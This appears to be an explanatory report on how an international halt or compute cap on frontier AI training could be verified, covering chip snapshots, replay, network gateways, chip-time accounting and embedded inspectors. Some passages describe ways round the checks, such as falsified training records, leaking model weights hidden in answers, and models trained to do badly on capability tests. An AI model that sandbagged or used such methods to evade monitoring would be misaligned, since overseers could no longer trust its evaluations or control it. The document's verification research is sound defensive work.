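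In *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (written for Project Syndicate and published in Mint), Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen give the example of a chip with one approved model's architecture and weights built into its circuits. Such chips already exist but sell poorly because companies replace their models so often, a problem that a long pause would remove. The newsletter writer falkai reports in *AI baked into silicon* that one maker, Taalas, can adapt its chip to a different model in around two months by changing two of about 100 metal layers.

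*Exstill* (2026) describes a less rigid design, a chip that has a model's architecture fixed in the silicon but loads the weights separately, so that owners can switch to any new model of the same shape. The chip cannot run arbitrary programs. Under a halt, though, the maker would have to add a lock that rejects unapproved weights, which a chip with the weights in its metal layers does not need. Without the lock, the chip could run an unlawful model trained elsewhere.

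Inspectors would do much of their work at the factory. Every chip from a production line follows the same master patterns, so inspectors could learn what millions of chips can do by checking one design and comparing a few finished chips with it. This is far less work than watching all those chips run. They would have to repeat the check whenever the patterns changed, which could be every two months at Taalas's pace.

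None of this helps during the first years. Fithian says the new chips would take time to produce, and meanwhile the parties would have to find and register the vast majority of the old ones and check that they were not training. The hardwired pause therefore begins as an ordinary training halt with refitted data centres, and its advantages appear only as owners retire the old chips. It does stop the stock of old chips from growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how long such agreements can last, finds that if computing power keeps growing during a pause that everyone obeys, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. A freeze on training-capable chips would remove much of that risk while still letting companies expand their services.

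The argument that such a pause can be inspected depends on the size of training runs. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and the Mint article estimates that a run well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The authors accept that a small run on one computer may be impossible to detect. Their plan is therefore designed for a high threshold and gives much less assurance about compliance with MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

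How fast training algorithms improve also matters, as the authors acknowledge. Suppose a run needs 100,000 chips at the start of the pause. After ten years, a violator would need about 3,100 chips of the same kind if algorithmic efficiency doubles every two years, or fewer than 100 if it doubles every year. A ten-year pause might be fairly easy to verify at first and nearly impossible by the end, unless the parties also slowed research on algorithms.

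The authors list other caveats. The parties might be unable to sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips. They would also have to monitor chip factories strictly. Politicians might lose patience, and the companies that own today's best models could become protected monopolies. The plan also assumes that both the United States and China want to pause if each can be confident that the other is pausing. Fithian told Nautilus that the verification tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become solid.

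The proposal would also allow "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, open work. These would help science, but inspectors there would have to judge what the chips were computing, as they would under a cap.

### Where the distinction weakens

Reinforcement learning is hard to classify as either training or inference. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, more than three quarters of the computation was inference. *The H20 Problem*, an Institute for Progress paper on a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, observes that inference has become central to training and fine-tuning.

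Attempted solutions are mostly text, which the limiters are designed to let through. According to the Alignment Forum essay, limits on traffic would therefore probably not slow reinforcement learning much if a state could do the rest of the work on hidden chips. The essay assumes that the hidden chips amount to about 5 per cent of the developer's computing power. That is plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median estimate for a covert Chinese project is 0.5 per cent of the world's stock, or about 4 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's chips.

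The essay proposes three stricter measures, and thinks any one of them would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

- Inspectors account for more than 95 per cent of the declared chips' computation or memory.
- They clear the chips' memory every few minutes, so that no hidden model can stay there.
- They replay a sample of the work so accurately that less than 0.01 per cent of the output could be something else.

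To clear memory, inspectors would have the chips fill it with random-looking data and then ask for pieces of that data back. A chip that had kept something else stored couldn't answer quickly. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19,200 gigabytes of memory, so to exclude a hidden model of one gigabyte, inspectors must account for all but 0.005 per cent of it. When the essay first appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of the three standards, but later added that at least the first and third were probably workable. The author expects such measures to gain at least a year, but possibly less if AI is already improving algorithms quickly.

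Chips with built-in weights avoid much of this difficulty. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at tasks, and the model keeps changing as it trains. A chip that can only run last year's model cannot produce those attempts.

It can still supply text for later training, however. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) discusses this. If a government ordered companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, a company could build up data during the pause and train on it afterwards. It might keep its customers' conversations, or buy text that a customer had generated with its model. On the figures above, Google's models process about 16 trillion tokens a day, more than the 15 trillion in the training run described at the start. Most of that is probably text that users put in, and much of it would make poor training data, but a company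 would have years to select the best.

The project suggests that companies promise not to buy AI-written data and not to train on what their customers send. Whistleblowers and auditors inside the companies would check that they comply. This is reasonable within one country, but foreign inspectors would have to verify a promise about training that has not happened yet. They could demand that companies delete their records, but it is hard to prove that no copy exists.

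A model can also become more capable without changes to its weights. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, noted that developers were turning to "reasoning" at inference time, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. He warned that regulation still largely assumed that progress comes from larger pretraining. Krueger argued that better tools and instructions have a similar effect. Programmers can also reduce the computation that inference needs, which lets the same chips run more copies of a model or let each copy work longer. A refitted data centre would permit all of these methods, since they count as inference under any definition.

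A check for training does not stop people from using dangerous models that already exist. For this reason, Barnett and colleagues treat the ability to restrict inference as separate from the ability to restrict training. They argue that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, governments need to control its use, and measures against training become less relevant. Of the possible halts, only a full shutdown lets the same inspection cover both training and inference.

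### What each version costs in lost use

Preparation largely determines which halt the parties could verify at short notice. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could pause its own companies with almost no preparation, by placing auditors inside them. An international pause is harder to verify because a state could tamper with the equipment in its own data centres. Without preparation, the project judged in August, each country might have to "temporarily shut down the large majority of their GPUs" (the type of AI chip Nvidia makes). With preparation, refits for inference could give high assurance fairly quickly while people kept using existing models.

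This is a small group's forecast, not a trial result, but the lead times in the Alignment Forum essay are consistent with it. If refits take about a year and nobody starts them before the agreement is signed, governments would have to either accept weak checks or leave chips idle for that year.

A full shutdown would cost far more than a pause in training. In September, analysts told the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) that companies could keep serving customers with current models during a training pause. One of them, Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis, expected no material slowdown in growth, though he was presumably not considering a ten-year pause, which would probably hurt growth more. A full shutdown would cut off most of the revenue at once. Anthropic reportedly took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about $126 million a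 day. At that rate, a year-long shutdown that stopped all its revenue would cost the company about $46 billion, not counting its customers' losses.

| Version | What people can still use | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Only models that run on chips outside the rule, such as those in phones | Nearly all large AI services, for as long as it lasts |
| Unprepared international pause | Whatever the remaining minority of chips can serve | Most large AI services until refits are ready |
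| Training halt with refitted sites | Existing models, mainly for text | New frontier models, and services such as video that need fast connections |
| Training halt with inference-only chips | Approved models, possibly at lower cost | New frontier models and, over time, most general-purpose AI chips |

Governments can reduce the loss by testing refits before they need them. The AI Futures Project recommends developing the equipment now. A trial at a few data centres would show whether services keep working at 100 kilobytes per second and how quickly engineers can convert a rack. No one would need to agree to a pause first.

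## Confirming that permitted training stays under its cap

Under capped development, a site full of chips training a frontier model may be lawful. Inspectors therefore need to know how much computation went into each model and whether the same chips did other work, not just whether the chips were used for training or inference. Suppose the cap is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a developer declares a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP that will keep 100,000 H100s busy for 26 days. The developer has to show that the run was no bigger than declared, preferably without giving a rival state its code, data or model weights.

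Confirming that training stays under a cap is a problem of workload verification, and the main ideas go back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a large language model. Later designs change where the monitoring equipment sits and who has to trust it, but they keep most of his procedure.

### From declaration to reconciliation

A full check would go roughly like this:

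1. The developer declares the run: the size of the model, the amount of data, the chips and the dates.
2. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training, along with the code and data that led from each checkpoint to the next. It sends inspectors a cryptographic hash of every record.
3. Monitors on the chips or the cables make their own record of what happened.
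4. Inspectors choose segments of the run at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats them to see whether the results match.
5. Inspectors add up the time the chips were working and compare it with the time the declared work should have taken.

A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Once inspectors hold the hash of a checkpoint, the developer cannot later pass off another checkpoint as the original. Inspectors can't learn anything useful about the contents from the hash alone. They also can't tell from it whether the contents are true, since a developer can hash a false record too.

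Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence that could expose a false record: security features inside the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They want each layer to be able to verify compliance alone, so that the whole system does not fail if one layer does. The table covers the technical methods.

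| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves unproved | What it exposes | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed records | The developer hasn't altered a record since committing to it | That the record was true or complete | The number and timing of records | Ordinary cryptography, in wide use |
| Snapshots by the chip | A given chip held given weights at a given moment | What other, unmonitored chips did | Hashes, then the full record if inspectors challenge one | Proposed; some chips have related features |
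| Taps at the edge of the cluster | Declared inputs and outputs match the real traffic | Work whose results stay inside | Hashes to inspectors; the developer must store the traffic itself | Designed, with prototypes under way |
| Taps inside the cluster | What servers sent to one another | Which program produced the traffic | Pieces of data and weights, to the computer that analyses them | Proposed; the analysis is unsolved |
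| Replay | Declared code and data produce the declared result | That the chips did nothing else | Code, data and weights, to the computer that repeats the work | Small experiments for training, a pilot for inference |
| Chip-time accounting | Little time was left for undeclared work | Anything smaller than the margin of error | Power use and efficiency | Proposed |

### Snapshots taken by the chip

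In Shavit's design, the firmware interrupts the chip at random, on average once every ten days. It copies the part of the model in the chip's memory, gives the copy to the owner to store and keeps a hash of it. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand. For each hash, the developer must later produce a training transcript, meaning the data, settings and checkpoints that led to those weights. Shavit thinks it plausible, but does not prove, that nobody could invent a second believable transcript that ends in exactly the same millions of weights.

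Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its security features. Inspectors therefore have to examine some chips in person for signs of tampering, and Shavit worked out how many. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses about 4,000 of them for a year on a forbidden run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. (He assumes that each chip runs at its full speed of 10^15 FLOP per second.) A chip picked at random has a 4 per cent chance of having taken part, and a chip that took part has a 95 per cent chance of having logged a snapshot in the past month. Each inspection then has a 3.8 per cent chance of finding evidence, and 60 inspections spread over the year have a chance of

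1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 90 per cent

of finding it at least once.

The number of inspections needed is proportional to the number of chips and inversely proportional to the size of the training run. For the world's stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, the same method would require about 3,100 inspections a year to enforce a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and about 1.5 million to enforce MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so enforcing the cap would take three or four inspectors and enforcing MIRI's limit would take about 1,500, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

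These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. It reliably catches only runs of about twice the limit, because an oversized run looks lawful until it passes the limit and may not trigger a snapshot soon afterwards. Inspectors can allow for this by setting the method's limit at half the cap, which doubles the number of inspections. The firmware also can't easily tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit expected owners would have to exempt some chips at first. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

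Baker and colleagues agree that monitoring from inside the chip would give inspectors the clearest view of its work, but they doubt that today's chips are secure enough. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features. A hardware flaw usually can't be fixed once the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Some chips already have related features that may be good enough for less hostile settings. The UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests on confidential material.

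### Replaying a sample of the run

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would repeat only a sample. Suppose they divide the declared run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP into 30,000 segments, each about 75 seconds of work for the 100,000 chips. Each segment has a 1 per cent chance of being selected. If the developer has falsified 300 segments, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, the same calculation as for the emptied servers at a closed site.

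Repeating the sample takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s can perform in 26 days. A trusted cluster a hundredth the size of the developer's could therefore keep up with the run.

The calculation assumes that inspectors draw the sample at random after the developer has committed to all its records. A developer that could predict the sample could falsify only the other segments. The calculation also assumes that replaying a false segment always exposes it. If a replay exposes a false segment only half the time, the chance of catching one drops to 78 per cent. Finally, it assumes 300 false segments. Even if replay always works, the chance is 26 per cent with 30 false segments and 1 per cent with one. Baker and colleagues note that a falsified record may show discrepancies in only a few places, so they would also check every segment with consistency tests that take little compute.

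Most importantly, the 95 per cent figure applies to false records, not missing ones. If the developer truthfully records its declared run but uses spare chips for something else, inspectors can repeat all 30,000 segments and find nothing wrong.

Even an honestly reported segment may not repeat exactly. Chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so inspectors must accept a near match. A dishonest developer can try to hide cheating within that tolerance. In some training experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, but few such tests exist.

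Inspectors also have to rule out a made-up training history that still produces the right results when rerun. Baker and colleagues describe several fairly simple checks for this. The developer can use starting weights and a data order that both sides know to be random, which makes it much harder to prepare data that steers the model to a chosen result. Inspectors can also test whether each checkpoint does especially well on the data it has just seen, as models normally do.

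Inspectors also need to check which weights a run started from, because the compute used to train those weights counts toward the cap. If a developer declares a new run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP but starts from a model that already took 2 × 10^26, inspectors may be able to reproduce every segment of the declared run even though the total of 6 × 10^26 exceeds the cap. They therefore need the model's training history back to its random initial weights, or back to an earlier model whose history they have already checked.

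Reinforcement learning weakens these checks, because nobody can fix a random order in advance for data that the model generates during training. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting how the model generated the data, which may work but adds another thing to verify. Since developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning, this gap is probably bigger than it was when Shavit wrote.

### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

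*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables that connect the cluster to the outside world instead of the chips. Every message in or out passes through a gateway, which hashes it and sends only the hash to the inspectors. The developer stores the messages. Inspectors later challenge a random selection of the hashes, and the developer has to produce the matching data for a secure facility to check. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 challenges have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^3,200) of catching at least one, however much traffic there was.

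Rival states would struggle to agree on a processor that neither could have tampered with, and the design does not need one. Passive glass splitters divide the light in the fibre, so each side can check a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The developer can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody altered the hashes on the way. Both sides contribute to the gateway's random numbers, so neither can choose them. The gateway also overwrites the unused parts of each message and releases messages on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the places where somebody could hide a signal.

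The gateway is meant to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving the cluster unnoticed, but it doesn't stop the work itself or limit hidden messages going in. The scheme also fails if the site has another connection to the outside, so inspectors still need the cameras and physical checks described for a closed site.

Cankaya and colleagues think the largest remaining leak is information hidden in a model's answers. They estimate that in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips serving users at full capacity could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days, even with replay checks. They expect to shrink this leak by making inference exactly reproducible, which is already possible if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. The leak should matter less at a site that only trains, because such a site has little reason to send out a constant stream of text. It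 mainly sends out the finished model, in a few large transfers that the developer can declare.

Taps between the servers would give inspectors more direct evidence of what the cluster is computing. Baker and colleagues point out that a tap recording 100 gigabytes per second fills a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so inspectors could keep only random samples. Nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm from such samples that the cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

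### Accounting for chip time

Since neither replay nor the gateway rules out extra work inside the cluster, inspectors also need to know whether the chips had time for any. The simplest method counts the hours during which the chips were active and subtracts the hours that the declared work explains:

hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation, the declared run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP accounts for 62.5 million chip-hours, which is all the time available on 100,000 chips over 26 days. But if the developer's engineers have reached 44 per cent without disclosing it, the run takes only 56.8 million chip-hours. The remaining 5.7 million are enough for another 9 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work.

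An error of that size hardly matters under a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, where it is less than 2 per cent of the total, but it is nine times MIRI's limit. Inspectors can't just assume the higher utilisation as a precaution, because an honest developer that achieves only 40 per cent would then seem to be hiding 5.7 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such a developer reach the expected efficiency, though a government might not want to give engineering advice to a rival's companies.

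Power meters can help inspectors narrow down how much computing took place. Inspectors might estimate the number of operations from the electricity used, or compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. Neither method is straightforward. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the type of work, and that power use depends on much besides the number of operations. They conclude that monitoring from outside the chip suits agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error.

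The margin an agreement can tolerate depends on its threshold. At the rate used earlier, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The table shows how much of that work inspectors must account for to rule out a hidden run of a given size.

| Hidden run to rule out | Share to account for at one site | Share if ten such sites could combine their spare time |
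|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 93 per cent | 99.3 per cent |
| 10^24 FLOP | 99.92 per cent | 99.992 per cent |

The figures in the first row look achievable with rough instruments, at least for one site. Those in the last row are far beyond what Baker and colleagues expect from sensors outside the chip. A generous cap is therefore much easier to verify by accounting than a strict one, provided the chips stay on.

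### A computer that both sides trust

A developer won't send its training data to a foreign government's computers for replay, and the foreign government won't believe a replay run on the developer's own. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, guard and inspect together. The developer sends in its encrypted records, and the hashes show that these are the records it committed to earlier. The inspectors send in their tests, which they can keep secret so the developer can't prepare for them, and ideally only the result leaves the data centre.

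At the developer's own site, either the chips' security features or devices on the network could produce the hashes. Harack and colleagues suggest using both in parallel, since a state that has found a weakness in one may not have found a weakness in the other.

This arrangement could reveal very little to the inspectors, perhaps only a yes or no for each test. But it gathers the most valuable secrets of several rival companies in one building, which would make it a target for intelligence services worldwide. Harack and colleagues say that a realistic plan for such a data centre still needs research. They also assume that the parties inspect all the hardware at the developers' sites and monitor it continuously, so the cryptography supplements physical inspection.

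A state that controls its own site has the advantage over inspectors at every stage. It can study the monitoring equipment for years, while the inspectors see the site only on terms the state has agreed to. It may also control the companies that make the chips. Combining several methods makes cheating harder, because the state has to defeat all of them and keep the false evidence consistent, but no one has yet measured how much harder.

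### What existed in 2026

Prototypes have begun to appear. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the summer or autumn of 2026, describes the hardware engineering firm's pilot, which puts network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s and recomputes some of the work. The firm is also working on network traffic hashing, power analysis and ways to wipe a chip's memory. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and is letting a government-funded team attack it. The exercise is more useful than a demonstration by the developer because that team controls the test plan and publishes the failures too.

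Amodo gives no results for either project. The recomputation software it uses, DiFR, checks inference, so the pilot tests whether a rack is serving a particular model more directly than whether a training run stayed under a cap. The pilot is also much smaller than the run in the example, since a single rack holds a few dozen chips and the run needs 100,000.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found in its 2026 report on pacing AI research that no verification technologies were mature and most of the promising ones still lacked a working prototype. Even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side. The cost of hardware is one obstacle. A rack of current AI servers can cost more than $3 million, and a good cluster for testing might cost tens of millions.

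Published estimates of the time needed vary with what the authors propose to build:

- Cankaya and colleagues think that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. So far they have a design and a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, some 2,500 times more, though other groups have built traffic-cleaning devices that run at that speed.
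- Harack and colleagues think that monitoring devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install.
- For a whole system that can verify rules on data-centre computing, they expect a few years of serious effort. They rate such rules as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of preparation.
- New security features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock.

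None of these figures comes from a finished project. The estimate of a few years rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can train across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly, but it also assumes that governments want the system to work. The time needed for hostile testing may be the most doubtful part, because each weakness testers find can require design changes.

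To speed this up, IFP proposes a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters, sign mock agreements with one another, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. The results seem a better guide to readiness than expert opinion. But the clusters would draw less than a megawatt, while 100,000 H100s draw more than 100 megawatts, so success wouldn't show whether verification works at that scale.

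### What a training halt could drop

IFP warns that without better technology, pacing AI development "could become a euphemism for pausing it", because governments would have only blunt measures such as large-scale inspections and shutdowns. IFP is wary of slowing AI down, so it has little reason to exaggerate how easy a halt would be to check. Published estimates suggest that inspectors could get data centres refitted for inference in about a year, while a full system for checking permitted frontier training would take several years.

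A training halt would spare inspectors the hardest parts of that system. They would not have to replay segments of frontier training, trace a model back to random starting weights or decide whether text generated by the model was legitimate training data. They could still replay inference to confirm that a site was running an approved model, but inference is easier to repeat exactly than training. They would also handle fewer secrets, because nobody would submit new training data or methods for frontier models.

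Verification would still require the register, the physical checks and some control over the traffic. Stopping a state from using permitted inference for reinforcement learning would also require chip-time accounting or precise replay. Under a halt with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the last row of the accounting table applies to every large site that stays on. The parties could avoid needing this precision by limiting traffic between racks and accepting that some reinforcement learning might go unnoticed, or by moving to inference-only chips. Under a full shutdown, inspectors could drop workload verification and rely on seals and meters.

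MIRI's version of a halt still requires a little training verification, because it allows approved runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. These runs are small enough for inspectors to repeat in full instead of checking a sample. A run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 2,900 chip-days, so a trusted cluster of 100 H100s could repeat it in a month. If developers carried out hundreds of such runs a year, inspectors would need a much larger trusted cluster or would have to go back to sampling.

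A temporary halt would only postpone the rest of the work. Before frontier training resumed under a cap, the parties would need the replay system, the gateways and the neutral data centre to be working. They could build and attack these systems during the halt, and practise on the saved records of training runs that finished before it began.

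## Placing inspectors inside AI companies

Chip monitoring can show how much computing a developer did. But some caps depend on what the computing was for or which AI model helped with the work, and the evidence for that is in the company's messages, code and job records. Foreign inspectors could go into the company and read them.

### What whole-lab inspectors would read

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) calls this approach whole-lab inspection and credits the premise to the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. The United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, examine hardware and question employees. They would also have read-only access to staff communications, work logs, code repositories and chip telemetry (automatic records of which jobs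 ran on which chips). The essay compares their access to that of a company's chief information security officer, except that they could not start, stop or change anything.

The argument that inspectors would need no new technology depends on the data companies already collect. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs of experiments to track their use of computing. Inspectors would mainly need accounts on those systems. The claim about keystrokes may be too broad, but a company can hardly share 100,000 chips among its teams without recording who ran what.

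A company would have too many records for inspectors to read themselves. If 4,000 employees each sent 50 messages a day and an inspector could read 2,000 a day, it would take 100 inspectors to read the messages alone, without reviewing any code. The essay suggests that inspectors direct AI agents to search the records, using either the company's own agents or outside ones they trust. The company's own agents seem a poor choice, since whoever trained them could also have trained them to overlook things.

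Inspectors with this access could learn several things that chip monitoring doesn't reveal. If engineers understated their chips' utilisation to free time for undeclared work, inspectors could find the true figure in the telemetry, and the engineers would probably have discussed it with colleagues. Inspectors could also see which old model a new run started from, whether a larger model wrote its training data, and whether twelve small post-training runs belonged to one plan.

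The essay goes further and proposes limits that only people inside the companies could check. To restrain AI systems that do AI research, inspectors would examine the jobs that use the most computing, monitor how much computing goes to internal inference, and enforce a limit on how long agents may work unsupervised. For post-training, they would look at which abilities a dataset targets. The rules might permit training in medicine, for example, while restricting general improvements. Separating the two takes judgement, because practice at diagnosing patients may also improve a model's general reasoning. The essay would also allow safety training that does not greatly increase capability, which requires someone to decide how large an increase is acceptable.

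Inspectors who saw only finished models would miss much of this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, would like to be one of these embedded evaluators, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, checking compliance with a rule about how a company builds its models does seem to require someone who can observe the development process.

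### Rules about how companies use their chips

The AI Futures Project drafted several such rules for American companies in August 2026. Two of them would require a company to use at least 70 per cent of its computing to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. A company with a million H100-equivalents would therefore have at most 50,000 left for developing better models.

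To check the customer share, auditors would compare telemetry with billing records and traffic leaving the building. They would have to decide whether a customer is genuine or is producing training data for the company. If they wrongly accepted just 1 per cent of the company's computing as customer service, the company would have 60,000 chips for development instead of 50,000, a fifth more.

The safety share could easily have led to disputes over what counts as safety research, since many projects improve both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this by requiring publication. A company that used these chips for capability research would fund the work alone and have to share the results with its competitors. Auditors would mostly check that the company had published its code and results. They would still have to judge exceptions, because some code would reveal the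 design of the company's best models, and researchers could ask to withhold more. The project would therefore set the safety minimum at about 5 per cent at first and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work.

These shares limit the pace of development but not the size of a training run. At the rate used earlier, 50,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is more than the looser cap of 5 × 10^26. The remaining 5 per cent also grows whenever the company buys chips. The project wants the government to measure capabilities and tighten the shares if progress is too fast. A company might train its models to do badly on those measurements, so auditors would search its records for signs of this and train the models further on AI research tasks to bring out hidden skill.

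Another rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, compared with Anthropic's present wait of 14 days. Inspectors would check when each model finished training, then read the logs to see which models researchers used and for what. They would have to decide what counts as helping with AI research. Writing training code obviously does, but summarising the training team's meetings is less clear. The project thinks inspectors could work this out with some practice. It would prefer to allow exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, unless companies abused them.

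The parties could also disagree about when a model was finished. If a company finished a model in January and gave it more post-training in September, it might claim that the model was still the January one. The parties could settle this by resetting the finishing date whenever the weights change. Inspectors could detect such changes by comparing hashes of the weights.

In the long run, the project would prefer a limit on risk, for instance less than a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month for each company. Several groups of assessors, with the same access as an employee, would forecast the risk from a company's operations over a coming period, and a weighted average of their forecasts would determine whether the company was under the limit. To illustrate the 1 per cent figure, the project uses a total AI takeover risk of 40 per cent, down from 75 per cent at full speed.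 Three companies, each at 1 per cent a month, would reach a combined risk of 40 per cent in about 17 months.

Here the assessors would read almost everything, including safety cases, monitoring logs and plans for handling a new model that turned out more capable than expected, but their conclusion would still be a judgement. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies would put pressure on assessors, and that a government could abuse the system to punish a company it disliked. It thinks corruption would be easier to catch under the compute shares, because there would be a record of chips doing forbidden work, while nobody can prove that an assessor's opinion was biased.

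A 2026 review of Anthropic gives some idea of how hard these judgements are. METR, an American non-profit that measures AI capabilities and risks, studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If a treaty had attached a penalty to that threshold, METR's finding would not have settled whether the penalty applied.

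METR also tried to measure how fast Anthropic was progressing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate of 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a speed limit had allowed twice the earlier rate, METR could not have told whether Anthropic had broken it. Asking staff would not have helped much, since users of the newest internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR was sure, however, that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which suggests that outsiders with good access can answer questions about chips more firmly than questions about pace.

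### What changes when the inspectors are foreign

The AI Futures Project would keep all these rules broadly the same in an international agreement. The main changes would be who inspects and how much they can see. The US can appoint auditors for American companies by itself, but under an international agreement it would have to agree on them with China, and each side would probably demand more access before it believed the other's figures for compute shares.

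For an international agreement, the project also wants hardware such as network taps, which it considers unnecessary for rules that bind only American companies. But such an agreement would leave more time to make difficult rules work. The project estimates that China would catch up about a year after an American halt, so rules that bind only American companies cannot provide much more than a year. A risk ceiling, which needs experienced assessors and agreed methods, may be more practical in an agreement that lasts for years.

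AI Frontiers is more optimistic about human inspectors. It says they could sustain an agreement for many years while the two countries developed better technology. The disagreement is mostly about how far inspectors can trust records that the host state could have altered.

### What embedded evaluators have received

No state has yet let another state's inspectors into its AI companies. The closest equivalent is embedding outside evaluators in the companies. In September, Amodei promised outside teams offices, access badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, the Los Angeles Times reported.

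Anthropic announced its first evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, within a week. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. The terms for METR followed in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

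OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. The table compares the two fullest arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can use | Office space, company hardware and most systems open to internal risk teams | Selected models, partly trained versions, training data and monitoring systems |
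| What they cannot see | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Internal Slack messages and anything outside the agreed scope |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first |
| Publishing | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Apollo may explain how this limits its conclusions |

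METR is also studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including partly trained versions of the model and the records of its attempts. The other two organisations have narrower technical tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

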